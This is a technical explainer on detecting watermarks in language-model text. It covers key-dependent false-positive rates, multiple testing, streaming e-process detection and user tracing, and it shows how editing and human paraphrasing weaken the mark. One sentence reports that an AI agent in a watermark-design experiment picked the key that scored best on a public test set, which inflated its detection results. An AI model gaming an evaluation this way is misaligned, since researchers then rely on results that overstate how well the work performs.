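More text usually makes a watermark easier to detect, because the surplus of green tokens grows faster than the standard deviation. An accidental surplus caused by an unlucky key grows the same way. The test measures only whether the green share differs from γ, so with enough text it will detect a difference of half a percentage point from either cause.

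### How far a key can shift the scores

How common such keys are depends on how much texts overlap. Suppose two unwatermarked texts each have *T* distinct context-token pairs and share *S* of them. The shared pairs have the same colours in both texts, and the colours of the other pairs are independent, so the two z-scores have a correlation of *S*/*T* over random keys.

The average z-score of a large collection of texts then varies from key to key. Its variance is the average of *S*/*T* over all pairs of texts, because the variance of an average of very many values is their average covariance. If two texts typically share 1% of their token pairs, the standard deviation across keys is 0.1. If they share 10%, it is 0.32.

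The next table gives the resulting false-positive rates per 100,000 texts at *z* > 4, assuming normal distributions and the same overlap between any two texts. The average over all keys is 3.2 in every row.

| Pairs that two texts share | Median key | Exceeded by 1 key in 20 | Exceeded by 1 key in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 12 | 29 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 11 | 56 |

Greater overlap gives most keys a false-positive rate below the nominal rate and a few keys a much higher one. A provider who draws a single key will probably get a good one, but can't tell from the average guarantee whether it has.

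The 2025 study's data allow an estimate of the overlap for short texts. Fernandez and colleagues scored 100 unwatermarked texts of 800 characters (about 200 tokens) with each of 50 keys, using a context width of 2. For the green-list watermark, the average p-value varied between keys with a standard deviation of 0.033 to 0.037, depending on the tokenizer. If the 100 p-values for each key were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.029. The variation beyond chance corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.07 in the average z-score, or a quarter of a percentage point in the green share.

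By this rough estimate, a key with a green share of 0.505 is about two standard deviations from the average at 200 tokens, which is unusual but not extreme. The estimate also implies that two such texts share only about one pair, which is plausible for a context width of 2 because a shared pair requires the same three tokens in a row.

Overlap tends to grow with length, because two long texts are more likely to contain the same common phrases. This is a second reason why fixed keys cause more problems for long texts. The overlap is even larger with a context width of 1. With no context (*h* = 0), every English text contains many of the same scored tokens.

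But deduplication limits how much a collection's average score can vary between keys. A deduplicated z-score has a variance of at most 1 over random keys, so the average has a standard deviation of at most 1, however long the texts are. Fernandez and colleagues warn that p-values collapse toward zero on long texts. That would require the green share to stay at 0.505 as the text grows, and with deduplication it usually won't. Each common phrase counts only once, so the text soon runs out of new ones, and most new pairs are rare ones whose colours have nothing to do with other texts.

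If the detector skips repeats, a shift of 1 at 10,000 tokens therefore requires a fairly unusual key. About 1 key in 30 shifts the average score by 1 or more if two texts of that length share 30% of their pairs, compared with about 1 in 1,300 if they share 10%. A shift of 1 also raises the false-positive rate less than 43-fold, because overlap between texts narrows the spread of scores around the shifted average. The increase is about 25-fold if texts share 10% of their pairs and about 5-fold if they share 30%. If the detector counts every repeat, each further "of the" adds to the surplus, so the average z-score has no such ceiling and can keep growing with √*T*.

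### Choosing a key by testing it

A provider can test its key before using it. Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 candidate keys for each combination of watermark and tokenizer, scored the 100 texts with each key, and kept the key with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share below any value *x* should equal *x*. The statistic is the largest absolute difference between the measured share and *x*.

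A hundred short texts are enough to reject a key that is badly wrong, like the one that puts the full stop in the first class, but too few to reliably detect a green share of 0.505. At 200 tokens, that share produces a true gap of about 0.06, while chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.09 with 100 texts. The chosen green-list keys had Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-values of 0.95 to 1.00, but the best of 50 perfectly good keys would be expected to reach about 0.98, so much of the selection is due to chance differences between samples.

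The sample contains even less information about rare false positives. A key that flagged 2% of human texts would still have a 13% chance of flagging none of the 100. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is also poorly suited to detecting them, because it responds mainly to the middle of the distribution. If 3% of texts had p-values close to zero, the gap there would be only 0.03.

A key that passes a test on short texts can still fail on long ones. The shift of 0.14 that is lost in the noise at 200 tokens could grow to 1 at 10,000 tokens, where a test on 100 texts would easily reveal it. A provider that intends to test whole reports or books should choose its key using documents of that length.

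In addition to the small sample, Fernandez and colleagues checked 1.5 million Wikipedia documents and found that the chosen keys' false-positive rates matched the theoretical ones. The documents averaged 715 tokens, and the longest had about 100,000. At the advertised rate, a collection this large should produce about 48 false positives, which is enough to test a rate that low. The result is strong evidence for Wikipedia articles, but a key that works well on encyclopedia prose may still mark the stock phrases of business letters or sermons as green.

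Choosing a key for its high detection rate can also give misleading results. Gloaguen and colleagues let AI agents design watermarks, and in an early version of the experiment, one agent picked the key that performed best on a public test set. With that key, the detector found 100% of watermarked texts after paraphrasing, compared with 92% for the worst of five other keys.

### Scoring the same texts with a hundred keys

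*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (Kim, An and Han, 2026) directly measured how much keys differ. Its watermark divides the vocabulary into four fixed bands, chosen so that words competing for the same position tend to fall into different bands. A hash of the key and the two preceding tokens decides which band is green. The distribution of the green count over random keys is known exactly.

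Researchers scored 600 unwatermarked responses from a diffusion language model with each of 100 keys, and found the z-score that 1% of the responses exceeded for each key. In theory, this threshold is 2.33. For their own watermark, it ranged from 2.12 to 2.93. For an earlier diffusion watermark, whose green lists depend only on the previous token, it ranged from 1.75 to 2.98. When they pooled the scores from all 100 keys, the thresholds were almost exactly the theoretical value, at 2.37 for their watermark and 2.33 for the earlier one.

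Some of this variation is noise. The 1% threshold for 600 responses depends on about six of the highest scores, and chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 0.15. With 100 keys, the lowest and highest thresholds would then differ by about 0.8. The range for the two-token context is 0.81, so it may be mostly chance. The range for the one-token context is 1.23, which is too wide to be chance alone and is consistent with texts overlapping more when contexts are short.

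If each key's threshold reflected a shift of its whole distribution, the key with a threshold of 2.98 would flag between 4% and 5% of responses at the theoretical threshold of 2.33, and the key with a threshold of 1.75 would flag about 0.2%.

Kim and colleagues also traced part of the shift to common phrases. In the earlier watermark's official code, the key happens to colour many of them red. The 202 pairs that occurred in at least 5% of the unwatermarked responses lowered the average z-score of those responses by 0.17. In watermarked responses, the same pairs raised the average by 0.18 or 0.30, depending on the bias, because the model avoided the red ones. Both effects widen the gap between watermarked and unwatermarked scores, so a comparison of watermarks that uses one key can favour whichever scheme happened to get the more favourable colouring.

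Kim and colleagues therefore set their thresholds on the pooled scores from all 100 keys. This makes the comparison fairer, but their 1% false-positive rate is again only an average over keys. A provider who adopts the watermark would still have to check the rate for its own key.

### A guarantee for most keys

Gloaguen and colleagues propose a formal requirement that they call soundness given a key. A detector meets it if, for every population of unwatermarked texts and every nominal false-positive rate α, the actual rate on that population exceeds α for at most a small share β of keys. They use β = 5%.

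Any detector whose p-values are valid on average over keys can meet this requirement by multiplying each p-value by 1/β, or 20. The detector then flags a text only if its original p-value is at most α/20, so the false-positive rate averaged over all keys is at most α/20. If more than 1 key in 20 had a rate above α, the average would exceed α/20.

In a deduplicated green-list test, the correction makes unedited text only slightly harder to detect. Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 for 95% of keys raises the threshold from 4 to about 4.66, which means four or five more green tokens for 200 tokens and γ = 0.5. Without the correction, the same argument shows that if the average rate is 3.2 in 100,000, at most 1 key in 20 can have a rate above 63 in 100,000.

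Gloaguen and colleagues also devised a test for schemes with too many bad keys. It works as follows:

1. The program draws 1,000 keys. For each one, it samples 20,000 unwatermarked texts of 512 tokens. Half are chatbot replies and half are Wikipedia articles in ten languages.
2. It counts the flagged texts at nominal rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. A key is suspect if its count would occur less than 1% of the time for a key with exactly the nominal rate. At 0.1%, that means 32 or more flagged texts instead of the expected 20.
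3. It rejects the scheme if there are clearly more suspect keys than the permitted 5% plus false alarms would explain. At the 0.1% rate, this takes about 86 keys out of 1,000.

The test tolerates small excesses because the strict definition counts every key with a false-positive rate above the target as bad. Even if a detector's average rate across keys exactly equals the target, some keys must be slightly above it unless all keys have the same rate.

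Of three existing watermarks, a version of Gumbel-max and Google's SynthID failed the test, and *TextSeal* passed. Without their safety margins, 23 of the 52 watermarks that the AI agents submitted would also have failed. But multiplying the p-values by 1.08 or less was enough for all but one of the submissions to pass. Compared with the smallest sufficient factor, the full factor of 20 reduced the share of paraphrased texts that the detector found by an average of 16 percentage points.

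This suggests that fixed keys do little harm at moderate thresholds when contexts are a few tokens wide. But the results don't include a green-list watermark, and the lowest nominal rate in the test is about 30 times the 3 in 100,000 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues advertised. At their rate, a sample of 20,000 texts would produce less than one false positive per key on average.

### Calibrating the key in use

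A provider can also measure how its own key scores human text instead of averaging over keys. *DENMARK* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a watermark that marks the meaning of short passages rather than individual tokens. Its detector compares a text's score with the scores of unwatermarked texts of similar length under the same key. If *k* of these *N* calibration texts score at least as high, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 1).

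Ma and colleagues prove that such a p-value controls the false-positive rate if the new text is exchangeable with the calibration texts, which roughly means it could equally well have been one of them. The proof doesn't assume anything about the colours of common phrases, because an unlucky key raises the calibration scores too. A green-list detector could use the same method.

However, the guarantee now depends on the writer, because it holds only for texts like those in the calibration set. A provider that calibrates on news articles has no guarantee for poems. The method also needs many calibration texts. With *N* of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*N* + 1), so reaching 3 in 100,000 takes more than 33,000 texts for each range of lengths.

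### Who gets flagged

Averaged over keys, the green-list test treats all writers alike, as intended. But under any one key, writers whose habitual phrases happen to be green get higher scores in everything they write. This is an inference from how the watermark works, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Gloaguen and colleagues measured it for individual writers.

Suppose that 40 of the 200 distinct pairs in each of a lawyer's letters are standard wording, and γ = 0.5. About 1 key in 50 makes 27 or more of those 40 pairs green. If 27 are green, a letter scores above 4 when at least 102 of its other 160 pairs are also green, which has a probability of about 3 in 10,000. That is about ten times the advertised rate, and it applies to every letter the lawyer writes until the provider changes the key.

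False positives also cluster among texts that share pairs. If two of a writer's texts share 20% of their pairs and the first is falsely flagged, the chance that the second is too is about 6 in 10,000, twenty times the nominal rate. If they share half their pairs, as two completed copies of a form might, the chance is about 150 in 10,000. A school that treated a second flagged essay as independent confirmation of the first would overstate the evidence.

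The closest measurement is a comparison of genres by Kim and colleagues, who scored human texts from several sources with one key at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. With one-token contexts, the detector flagged 2.1% of 1,000 news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, significantly more than 1%, but only 0.4% of news pages from C4. The second figure is one text out of 284, so the true difference could be much smaller. With two-token contexts, the rates for the same two sources were 0.8% and 1.8%, neither significantly above 1%.

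Gloaguen and colleagues' definition allows a detector to exceed its nominal false-positive rate under up to 5% of keys for any given population of texts. One person's writing is such a population. Even a detector that meets the definition could therefore be expected to exceed the nominal rate for up to 5% of writers under a single key, and changing the key would only change which writers are affected.

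To check an accusation, the provider can run the same key on texts that the accused writer wrote before the watermark existed. If those texts also score well above zero on average, the writer's usual phrasing scores high under that key, and the flagged text is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests.

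## Many tests, many keys and continuous checking

The rate of 3 in 100,000 applies to a single test with one key on one text of a length fixed in advance. But detectors in use often search a long document for a watermarked passage, try a separate key for each user, or check a chatbot's output while it is still writing. Each additional test gives an unwatermarked text another chance to score above 4 by luck.

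### Searching for a watermarked passage

A single watermarked paragraph in a long human report barely raises the report's overall z-score. In their second paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore introduced WinMax, a detector that computes the z-score of every window (every unbroken stretch of tokens) and keeps the highest. If *G*ₖ is the number of green tokens among the first *k*, the WinMax score is

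max over *i* < *j* of (*G*ⱼ − *G*ᵢ − γ(*j* − *i*)) / √(γ(1 − γ)(*j* − *i*))

A text of 600 tokens has 600 windows of one token, 599 of two tokens and so on, for a total of 180,300. If each window in an unwatermarked text had a 3.2 in 100,000 chance of scoring above 4, an average of 5.7 windows would do so. Overlapping windows share most of their tokens, so these high scores come in clusters, but false positives are still common.

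The effect is clearest in the shortest windows. With γ = 0.25, six green tokens in a row score 4.2. About 10% of unwatermarked 600-token texts contain such a run, more than 3,000 times the nominal rate, and 84% of 10,000-token texts do. With γ = 0.5, a run needs 17 green tokens to score above 4, and about 0.2% of 600-token texts contain one, 70 times the nominal rate. Counting windows that include a few red tokens raises all these figures.

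The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. It works even for overlapping windows because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For 180,300 windows, each window's exact p-value must be below 1.8 in 10 billion. With γ = 0.5, a 200-token window then needs 145 green tokens instead of 129. Most watermarked passages of that length would still be detected, since they averaged 159.5 green tokens in the original experiments at δ = 2. But no passage shorter than 33 tokens can be detected, even if every token is green.

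Kirchenbauer and colleagues instead ran WinMax on unwatermarked text and chose the threshold that gave the false-positive rate they wanted. This accounts for the overlap, so it allows a lower threshold than Bonferroni. However, their usual sample of about 500 unwatermarked texts is too small to set a threshold for a rate of 3 in 100,000, and their plots comparing WinMax with other detectors cover false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. The threshold needed for a given rate also rises with document length, so one chosen on 600-token texts is too low for a 10,000-token report.

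A newer method called BELL comes with a proof. Wang, Ma and Ma (2026), in *Query-Efficient Scan-and-Search Watermark Localization*, base it on e-values. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, the chance of an e-value of 1/α or more is then at most α. BELL works as follows:

1. It divides a document of *N* tokens into blocks and computes an e-value for each block from some or all of its tokens.
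2. It ranks the blocks from the highest e-value to the lowest.
3. It flags as many blocks from the top of the ranking as it can, provided that the lowest e-value among them is at least *N*/(α*C*), where *C* is the number of tokens in the flagged blocks.

For 40 blocks of equal length and α = 5%, a block flagged alone needs an e-value of 800, while five blocks flagged together need only 160 each.

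If the e-values are valid, the share of flagged tokens that lie in unwatermarked blocks is at most α on average. This holds even if the blocks are dependent and the choice of where to test next depends on earlier results. In a document with no watermark, any flag makes that share 100%, so the chance of flagging anything is at most α.

Wang and colleagues tested BELL at α = 5% on the green-list watermark and three others, and the measured share stayed below 5% in every setting. Each test document contained five watermarked regions, so the experiments don't show how often BELL flags a document written entirely by people. The 5% limit is about 1,600 times the advertised rate of 3.2 in 100,000. BELL could use the advertised rate as α, but to flag just one block out of 40, that block would need an e-value of about 1.3 million.

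### One key for each user

A provider may test a text with many keys because it has replaced old ones, or because it gives each user a separate key to trace who generated a text. If each of *M* keys has an independent chance *p* of flagging an unwatermarked text, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*M*. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

For 1,000 keys and *p* = 3.2 in 100,000, this is 3.1%.

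The original 2023 watermark paper proposed the Bonferroni correction for a detector that tries several keys. The table shows the effect of adding keys for a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, using the normal approximation. The last two columns give the threshold that keeps the overall false-positive rate at 3.2 in 100,000.

| Keys tested | False positives at *z* > 4 | Corrected threshold | Green tokens needed |
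|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 4.00 | 129 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 4.98 | 136 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 5.41 | 139 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 5.81 | 142 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 6.54 | 147 |

A large number of keys makes the test useless without the correction. The correction raises the required number of green tokens by only 18 for a million keys, because the tail of the normal curve falls steeply.

The correction assumes that each p-value is correct, which again requires deduplication. If the detector counts every repeat, the list of forty names has a 4.5% chance of scoring above 4 with any one key. A detector that tried a hundred keys would flag it with 99% probability.

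Fernandez and colleagues tested user tracing in their 2023 paper. Their detector computes a p-value for each user's key, picks the user with the lowest, and applies the formula above to get an overall p-value. Generating separate random numbers for each user would be slow, so they shift one list of random numbers by a different amount for each user, which lets the detector compute all the scores together.

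In one simulation, 1,000 users each generated 100 texts with Guanaco-7B. The texts averaged 149 tokens, with γ = 0.25, δ = 3 and a context width of 4. The simulation imitated a larger service by adding users who had written nothing. With 100,000 users and an overall false-positive rate of 1 in a million, the detector traced about half of the texts to the right user. For the green-list watermark, each tenfold increase in the number of users lowered this share by about four or five percentage points.

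Tracing can also attribute a watermarked text to the wrong user. Fernandez and colleagues found no such errors at this scale. With 100,000 users and an overall false-positive limit of 1 in a million, the winning key needs a p-value of about 1 in 100 billion. A wrong key would have to reach that by luck and also beat the right key, and the chance that any wrong key does so is at most about 1 in a million. A false positive on human text is worse than in ordinary detection because it implicates a particular person. Some keys happen to make common phrases green, so false positives will also implicate some users more often than others.

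Fu and Russell (2025) report in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* that false positives increase with the number of keys when a detector takes the highest score over all keys without holding the overall false-positive rate fixed. With a Gumbel-max watermark, the rate rose from 17.8% for 20 keys to 29.5% for 2,000. They had tuned the thresholds on 500 development texts, which probably explains why the rate wasn't far higher for 2,000 keys. Their theoretical limit has the form 1 − (1 − *q*)^*M*, which grows at most in proportion to the number of keys, *M*, although they describe its growth as exponential.

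The Dual Watermark uses two signals, one that is the same for all users and one that identifies the user. A hash of the preceding tokens determines which signal each token carries. The detector uses only the shared signal to test whether the text is watermarked, so the number of users no longer affects the false-positive rate.

In the main experiment, with 1,000 possible users, the false-positive rate fell from 23.1% to 10.9%. The share of texts for which the detector got everything right, including the user, fell from 75.4% to 71.5%, because fewer tokens identified the user. With a watermark that divides the vocabulary into several parts, which is more similar to the green-list watermark, the false-positive rate fell from 12.0% to 1.8%, still more than 500 times the advertised rate, and accuracy rose slightly.

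For a green-list watermark, the Bonferroni correction may well be the better choice. Suppose a 200-token text has 80% green tokens on average and γ = 0.5. If half the tokens carry the shared signal, the detector needs 71 green tokens out of those 100, and it misses about 1% of watermarked texts. With 1,000 users, the corrected test on all 200 tokens misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 watermarked texts, and its miss rate reaches 1% only at about a million users.

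### Checking the text as it arrives

A platform may want to stop an automated account before it finishes writing, so it might check the text after every token and raise an alarm as soon as *z* exceeds 4. With γ = 0.25, this can happen after six tokens if all are green, after eight if one is red, or after ten if two are red. Checking this way flags 75 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts within the first ten tokens, about 24 times the nominal rate.

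Part of this excess comes from using the normal curve on very short texts, but an exact test has the same problem. The z-score of an unwatermarked text rises and falls as the text grows. Continuous checking flags the text if the score ever exceeds the threshold, even if it falls again straight afterwards, while a test at a fixed length uses only the score at that length. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the z-score of an endless series of independent colours will eventually exceed any fixed threshold, although for a threshold of 4 this could take an extremely long text.

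An e-process avoids this problem. It is a running score *M*ₜ that starts at 1, never becomes negative and, under the null hypothesis, has an average of at most 1 whenever one decides to stop, even if that decision depends on the score so far. Ville's inequality then says that

*P*(*M*ₜ ≥ 1/α at any time *t*) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the detector stops the first time the score reaches 1/α. If the score reached 1/α with probability above α, the average score at stopping would be above 1, which the definition rules out.

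For the green-list watermark, an e-process can work like a series of fair bets. With γ = 0.5, the detector could multiply its score by 1.6 for each green token and by 0.4 for each red one. For unwatermarked text, these factors average exactly 1. After green, green, red and green tokens, the score is 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4 × 1.6, or about 1.64. The detector flags the text when the score reaches about 31,600, which limits false positives to 3.2 in 100,000.

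If 80% of a watermarked text's tokens are green, the score reaches the limit after about 55 tokens on average, though some texts can take more than 100. A z-test at a fixed length would need about 88 tokens to detect 98% of such texts. The disadvantage of continuous checking is clearer with a weaker watermark. At 200 tokens, the e-process needs 140 green tokens to reach the limit, compared with 129 for a single z-test.

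The waiting time is roughly proportional to ln(1/α). Detection at the advertised false-positive rate therefore takes about 3.5 times as many tokens as at 5%, the rate researchers often use to test such methods.

Su, Wang and Zhao (2026) developed this approach for watermarks in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* and tested it on Gumbel-max. Their detector uses earlier tokens to learn how much to bet on the next one, and they recommend averaging two e-processes that learn in different ways. In simulations and on text from OPT-1.3B, the false-positive rate of standard tests rose quickly under continuous checking, while the e-processes kept it within the limit. The best standard test often detected more watermarked texts of a given length, but the averaged e-process was roughly comparable and sometimes did better when the model's sampling was less random.

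Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026) describe another detector for Gumbel-max in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*. It needs only a few running totals instead of the full history of scores. They set the false-positive limit at 5% and generated text with two 1.3-billion-parameter models, using 500 prompts. Under continuous checking, the false-positive rates of all the e-processes stayed below 5%, while those of the standard tests went far above it. In simulations, the e-processes detected about as many watermarked texts as the standard tests and stopped much earlier.

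These guarantees assume that each token brings fresh randomness from the key. In *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection*, Ma (2026) points out that repeated contexts can violate this assumption. Ma's own Gumbel-max detector satisfies Ville's inequality in theory, but Ma doesn't claim that the guarantee holds for the real texts in the experiments. The betting scheme above has the same weakness unless it skips repeats. In a long row of newlines, for example, 23 copies of one green pair are enough to raise the score from 1 to the limit.

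Ville's inequality holds for every e-process, so its threshold of 1/α may be higher than necessary for a particular one. In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose running the detector on many unwatermarked sequences up to a fixed maximum length, recording the highest score in each, and using those scores to set the threshold. They prove that this controls the false-positive rate if the new text is exchangeable with the reference sequences, and they report improved detection for an existing watermark e-process. The threshold is valid only up to the chosen length, and a false-positive rate of 3.2 in 100,000 requires more than 31,000 reference sequences. For a deduplicated green-list test, simulated coin tosses could provide these sequences.

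### A billion documents

Even if the detector tests each text once with one key, a large service will produce many false positives. At the nominal rate, a billion human documents produce about 32,000 false positives. Raising the threshold to 6 would reduce this to one if the normal curve were exact, but for 200-token texts with γ = 0.25, the exact binomial calculation gives about nine.

Whether 32,000 false flags is a lot depends on how many flags are correct. Suppose that 1 text in 10,000 is watermarked and that the detector catches 98% of those. In a million texts, it correctly flags 98 of the 100 watermarked ones and wrongly flags about 32 of the other 999,900. About 24% of its flags are therefore wrong, even though the false-positive rate is only 0.003%.

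This is an application of Bayes' theorem. If a share π of texts is watermarked, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

(1 − π)*f* / ((1 − π)*f* + π*d*)

The table shows this share for a detection rate of 98%. The last column uses the false-positive rate of 3.1% that results from trying 1,000 keys without a correction.

| Share of texts with the watermark | Wrong flags, one key | Wrong flags, 1,000 keys uncorrected |
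|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 22% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 24% | 99.7% |
| 0.001% | 76% | 99.97% |

The relevant share is the share of texts marked with the key being tested, not the share written by machines in general. A larger share of flags will therefore be wrong for a little-used model than for a popular one with an equally accurate detector. The share of marked texts also depends on which texts people submit. If a teacher checks only essays that already look suspicious, the watermark is probably more common among them, so a flag is more likely to be right than one with the same score from a routine scan of every essay in the country.

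## Edited and mixed text

The calculations so far have treated each text as either watermarked or not. Many real texts are a mixture, because people revise a chatbot's draft or paste a few of its paragraphs into their own report. Mixing weakens the watermark and changes what a flag means. A watermark that is stronger to begin with can survive more editing.

### The mark in unedited text

The share of green tokens in watermarked text depends on how much choice the model has. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure this choice with a quantity they call spike entropy. If *p*ₖ is the probability of token *k*, and *m* is a positive constant called the modulus, the spike entropy is

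*S*(*p*, *m*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ / (1 + *m* *p*ₖ)

Spike entropy is lowest, at 1/(1 + *m*), when one token has all the probability, and highest, at *N*/(*N* + *m*), when all *N* tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Its formula divides each token's probability *p* by 1 + *mp*, which shrinks the contribution of very likely tokens, because the bias can't easily displace them.

Their Theorem 4.2 gives a minimum for the expected number of green tokens. Let *A* = *e*^δ, the factor by which the bias multiplies the odds of green against red. If the average spike entropy over a text of *T* tokens is at least *S**, with modulus *m* = (1 − γ)(*A* − 1)/(1 + (*A* − 1)γ), then

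expected green count ≥ *T* · *S** · γ*A* / (1 + (*A* − 1)γ)

The theorem assumes ordinary sampling and a truly random green list at each position. The proof takes one token *k*, supposes that it is green, and averages its boosted probability over all the ways to fill the rest of the green list. By Jensen's inequality, this average is lowest when all the other tokens are equally likely, and in that case it is at least

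*A* *p*ₖ / (1 + (*A* − 1)γ + (*A* − 1)(1 − γ)*p*ₖ)

Token *k* is green with probability γ, so multiplying by γ and adding up over the vocabulary gives the theorem.

For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, *A* is 7.39, the modulus is 0.76 and the last factor in the theorem is 0.88. Spike entropy can then range from 0.57 to almost 1. About 500 texts of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B averaged 0.807 in spike entropy, so the theorem predicts an average of at least 142.2 green tokens per text. The observed average was 159.5, well above the 129 needed for a score above 4.

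The bound is loose when several next words are plausible and nearly exact when only one is. In the toy vocabulary of four animal names, the theorem guarantees an average green probability of at least 74% after "She drew a picture of a", and the true average over all colourings is 88%. After "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", the guarantee is 50.1% and the true average is 50.3%. At the lowest possible spike entropy, the bound is γ*T* green tokens, the same number expected in human text.

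The detector caught 98.4% of these texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that it has about a 5 in 10 million chance of missing a text with average entropy and 159.5 expected green tokens, so typical texts can't explain the 1.6% it missed. Nearly all of the misses come from texts where the model had unusually little choice of next token. When the group excluded the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy, the detector caught all of the remaining 375.

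### Predictable and memorised text

One of the missed texts continues a local sports report in which a player says "we copped a few floggings". The model had evidently memorised the article, because it reproduced the human continuation almost word for word, both with and without the watermark. The text's spike entropy was 0.58, barely above the minimum. The watermarked version scored −1.13 and the unwatermarked version −1.27.

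Any watermark detector that looks only at the tokens must give the same result for an article and a model's exact copy of it. If it correctly leaves the human author's article unflagged, it will also miss the copy.

Templates have a similar effect. The hockey report with its row of time zones had a spike entropy of 0.62, and its watermarked continuation scored 2.40. In their second paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found the weakest watermarks in GitHub code, where syntax limits the choice of the next token. Watermarks were also weaker in legal texts than in news or Wikipedia articles.

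Short factual answers hardly carry the watermark. The group put 1,000 trivia questions to two chat models, and the watermarked answers had average scores between 0.5 and 1.3, depending on the model and the hash. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, usually produced a weaker watermark than LLaMA itself, apparently because its next word is more predictable. Detection rates for free-running news text therefore don't reliably predict detection rates for a chatbot's answers.

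### What one edit changes

Editing one token can change its colour and the colours of the next *h* tokens, up to *h* + 1 in total. If the editor doesn't know the green lists, each affected token is green afterwards with probability γ, as in any human text.

Suppose someone changes a random share *r* of the tokens. A position keeps its mark only if its own token and the *h* tokens before it are all unchanged, which has probability (1 − *r*)^(*h*+1). The average z-score is multiplied by this same probability. The table shows the result for a 200-token text with γ = 0.5 and 80% green tokens before editing, which gives an original z-score of about 8.5.

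| Tokens changed | *h* = 0 | *h* = 1 | *h* = 2 | *h* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 5.9 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

As the table shows, wide contexts prevent false positives from repeated phrases but also make the watermark fragile when text is edited. A detector that skips repeats eases this tradeoff because it doesn't need a wide context to control false positives within a text.

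The minimum hash also limits the effect of edits, since a single token in the window determines each green list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the chance that one edit changes the green list at a later position in the window's reach at 1/*h*. This omits cases where the new token has the smallest value, and including them gives 2/(*h* + 1), or 40% for *h* = 4. An edit then changes the green lists at 1.6 later positions on average, compared with 4 for a hash that uses the whole window. In the second paper's tests with machine paraphrasing, SelfHash with a width of 4 survived better than the simple scheme with a width of 1.

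The first paper also works out a worst case for the hard watermark. A text has 1,000 tokens, all green, and someone who knows every green list changes 200 of them so that each change turns two tokens red. That leaves 600 green tokens and a score of

*z* = 2(600 − 500)/√1000 ≈ 6.3

The text is still far above the threshold. But this result applies only to the hard watermark, because the calculation assumes that every token starts green, which isn't true of the soft watermark that people use. If 800 of the 1,000 tokens start green, the same 200 changes leave 400, and the score is −6.3. The soft version does much better against ordinary edits, made without knowledge of the lists. Two hundred scattered changes would leave about 680 green tokens and a score of about 11.

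In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured the effect of edits by having a second language model replace words in about 490 watermarked texts of 200 tokens. With ordinary sampling, γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and *h* = 1, the detection rate fell from 98.4% to 81.9% when the model replaced 10% of the words, and to 35.3% when it replaced 30%. With beam search, which produces a stronger watermark, the rate fell from 99.8% to 83.4% at 10% and 65.2% at 30%. Replacing 30% of the words also made the prose worse, roughly tripling its perplexity.

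These losses are larger than expected from the table. At 30% and *h* = 1, the average score should be about 4.2, so a little over half of the texts should remain detectable. One likely reason is that a word can consist of several tokens, so replacing it disturbs more positions than changing a single token. Texts also differ in how strong their watermark was before editing.

### Rewritten text

A paraphrase replaces far more than 30% of the words, but rarely all of them. Names, technical terms and stock phrases tend to remain, and each unchanged run of more than *h* tokens keeps some of its original colours. The share of green tokens therefore stays slightly above γ, and the difference is detectable if the text is long enough.

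Suppose the green count is γ*T*(1 + ε), so that ε is the relative excess of green tokens. The surplus is εγ*T*, and dividing by the standard deviation gives

*z* = εγ*T* / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)) = ε√(*T*γ/(1 − γ))

Solving for the length gives the formula in the second paper:

*T* = *z*²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

If γ = 0.25 and 30% of the tokens are green, ε is 0.2, and an average score of 4 requires 1,200 tokens. Because 4 is the average, only about half of such texts would score above it at that length. Catching 98% of them takes about 2,900 tokens. Halving the excess of green tokens over 25% quadruples the length needed for an average score of 4.

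Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked 14 graduate students with writing experience to rewrite watermarked answers so as to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length. The best performers won gift certificates. After the rewriting, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a nominal false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. With γ = 0.25, detection at that length requires about 252 green tokens, compared with the 200 expected in unwatermarked text.

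The amount of text needed for detection varied widely between writers. For two of them, about 250 tokens were enough because they left so much of the watermark in place. One strong paraphraser didn't submit enough text for a conclusive result. The 800-token figure comes from joining each writer's passages together, so it doesn't mean that the detector would catch a single rewritten answer of 250 words.

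The starting texts also had unusually strong watermarks. The group used δ = 4 instead of its standard 2, and kept only passages longer than 200 tokens with scores above 9. This made sense for studying how a watermark fades, since a weak one would have left little to measure. But an average chatbot answer with a milder bias would need considerably more than 800 tokens for detection after the same treatment.

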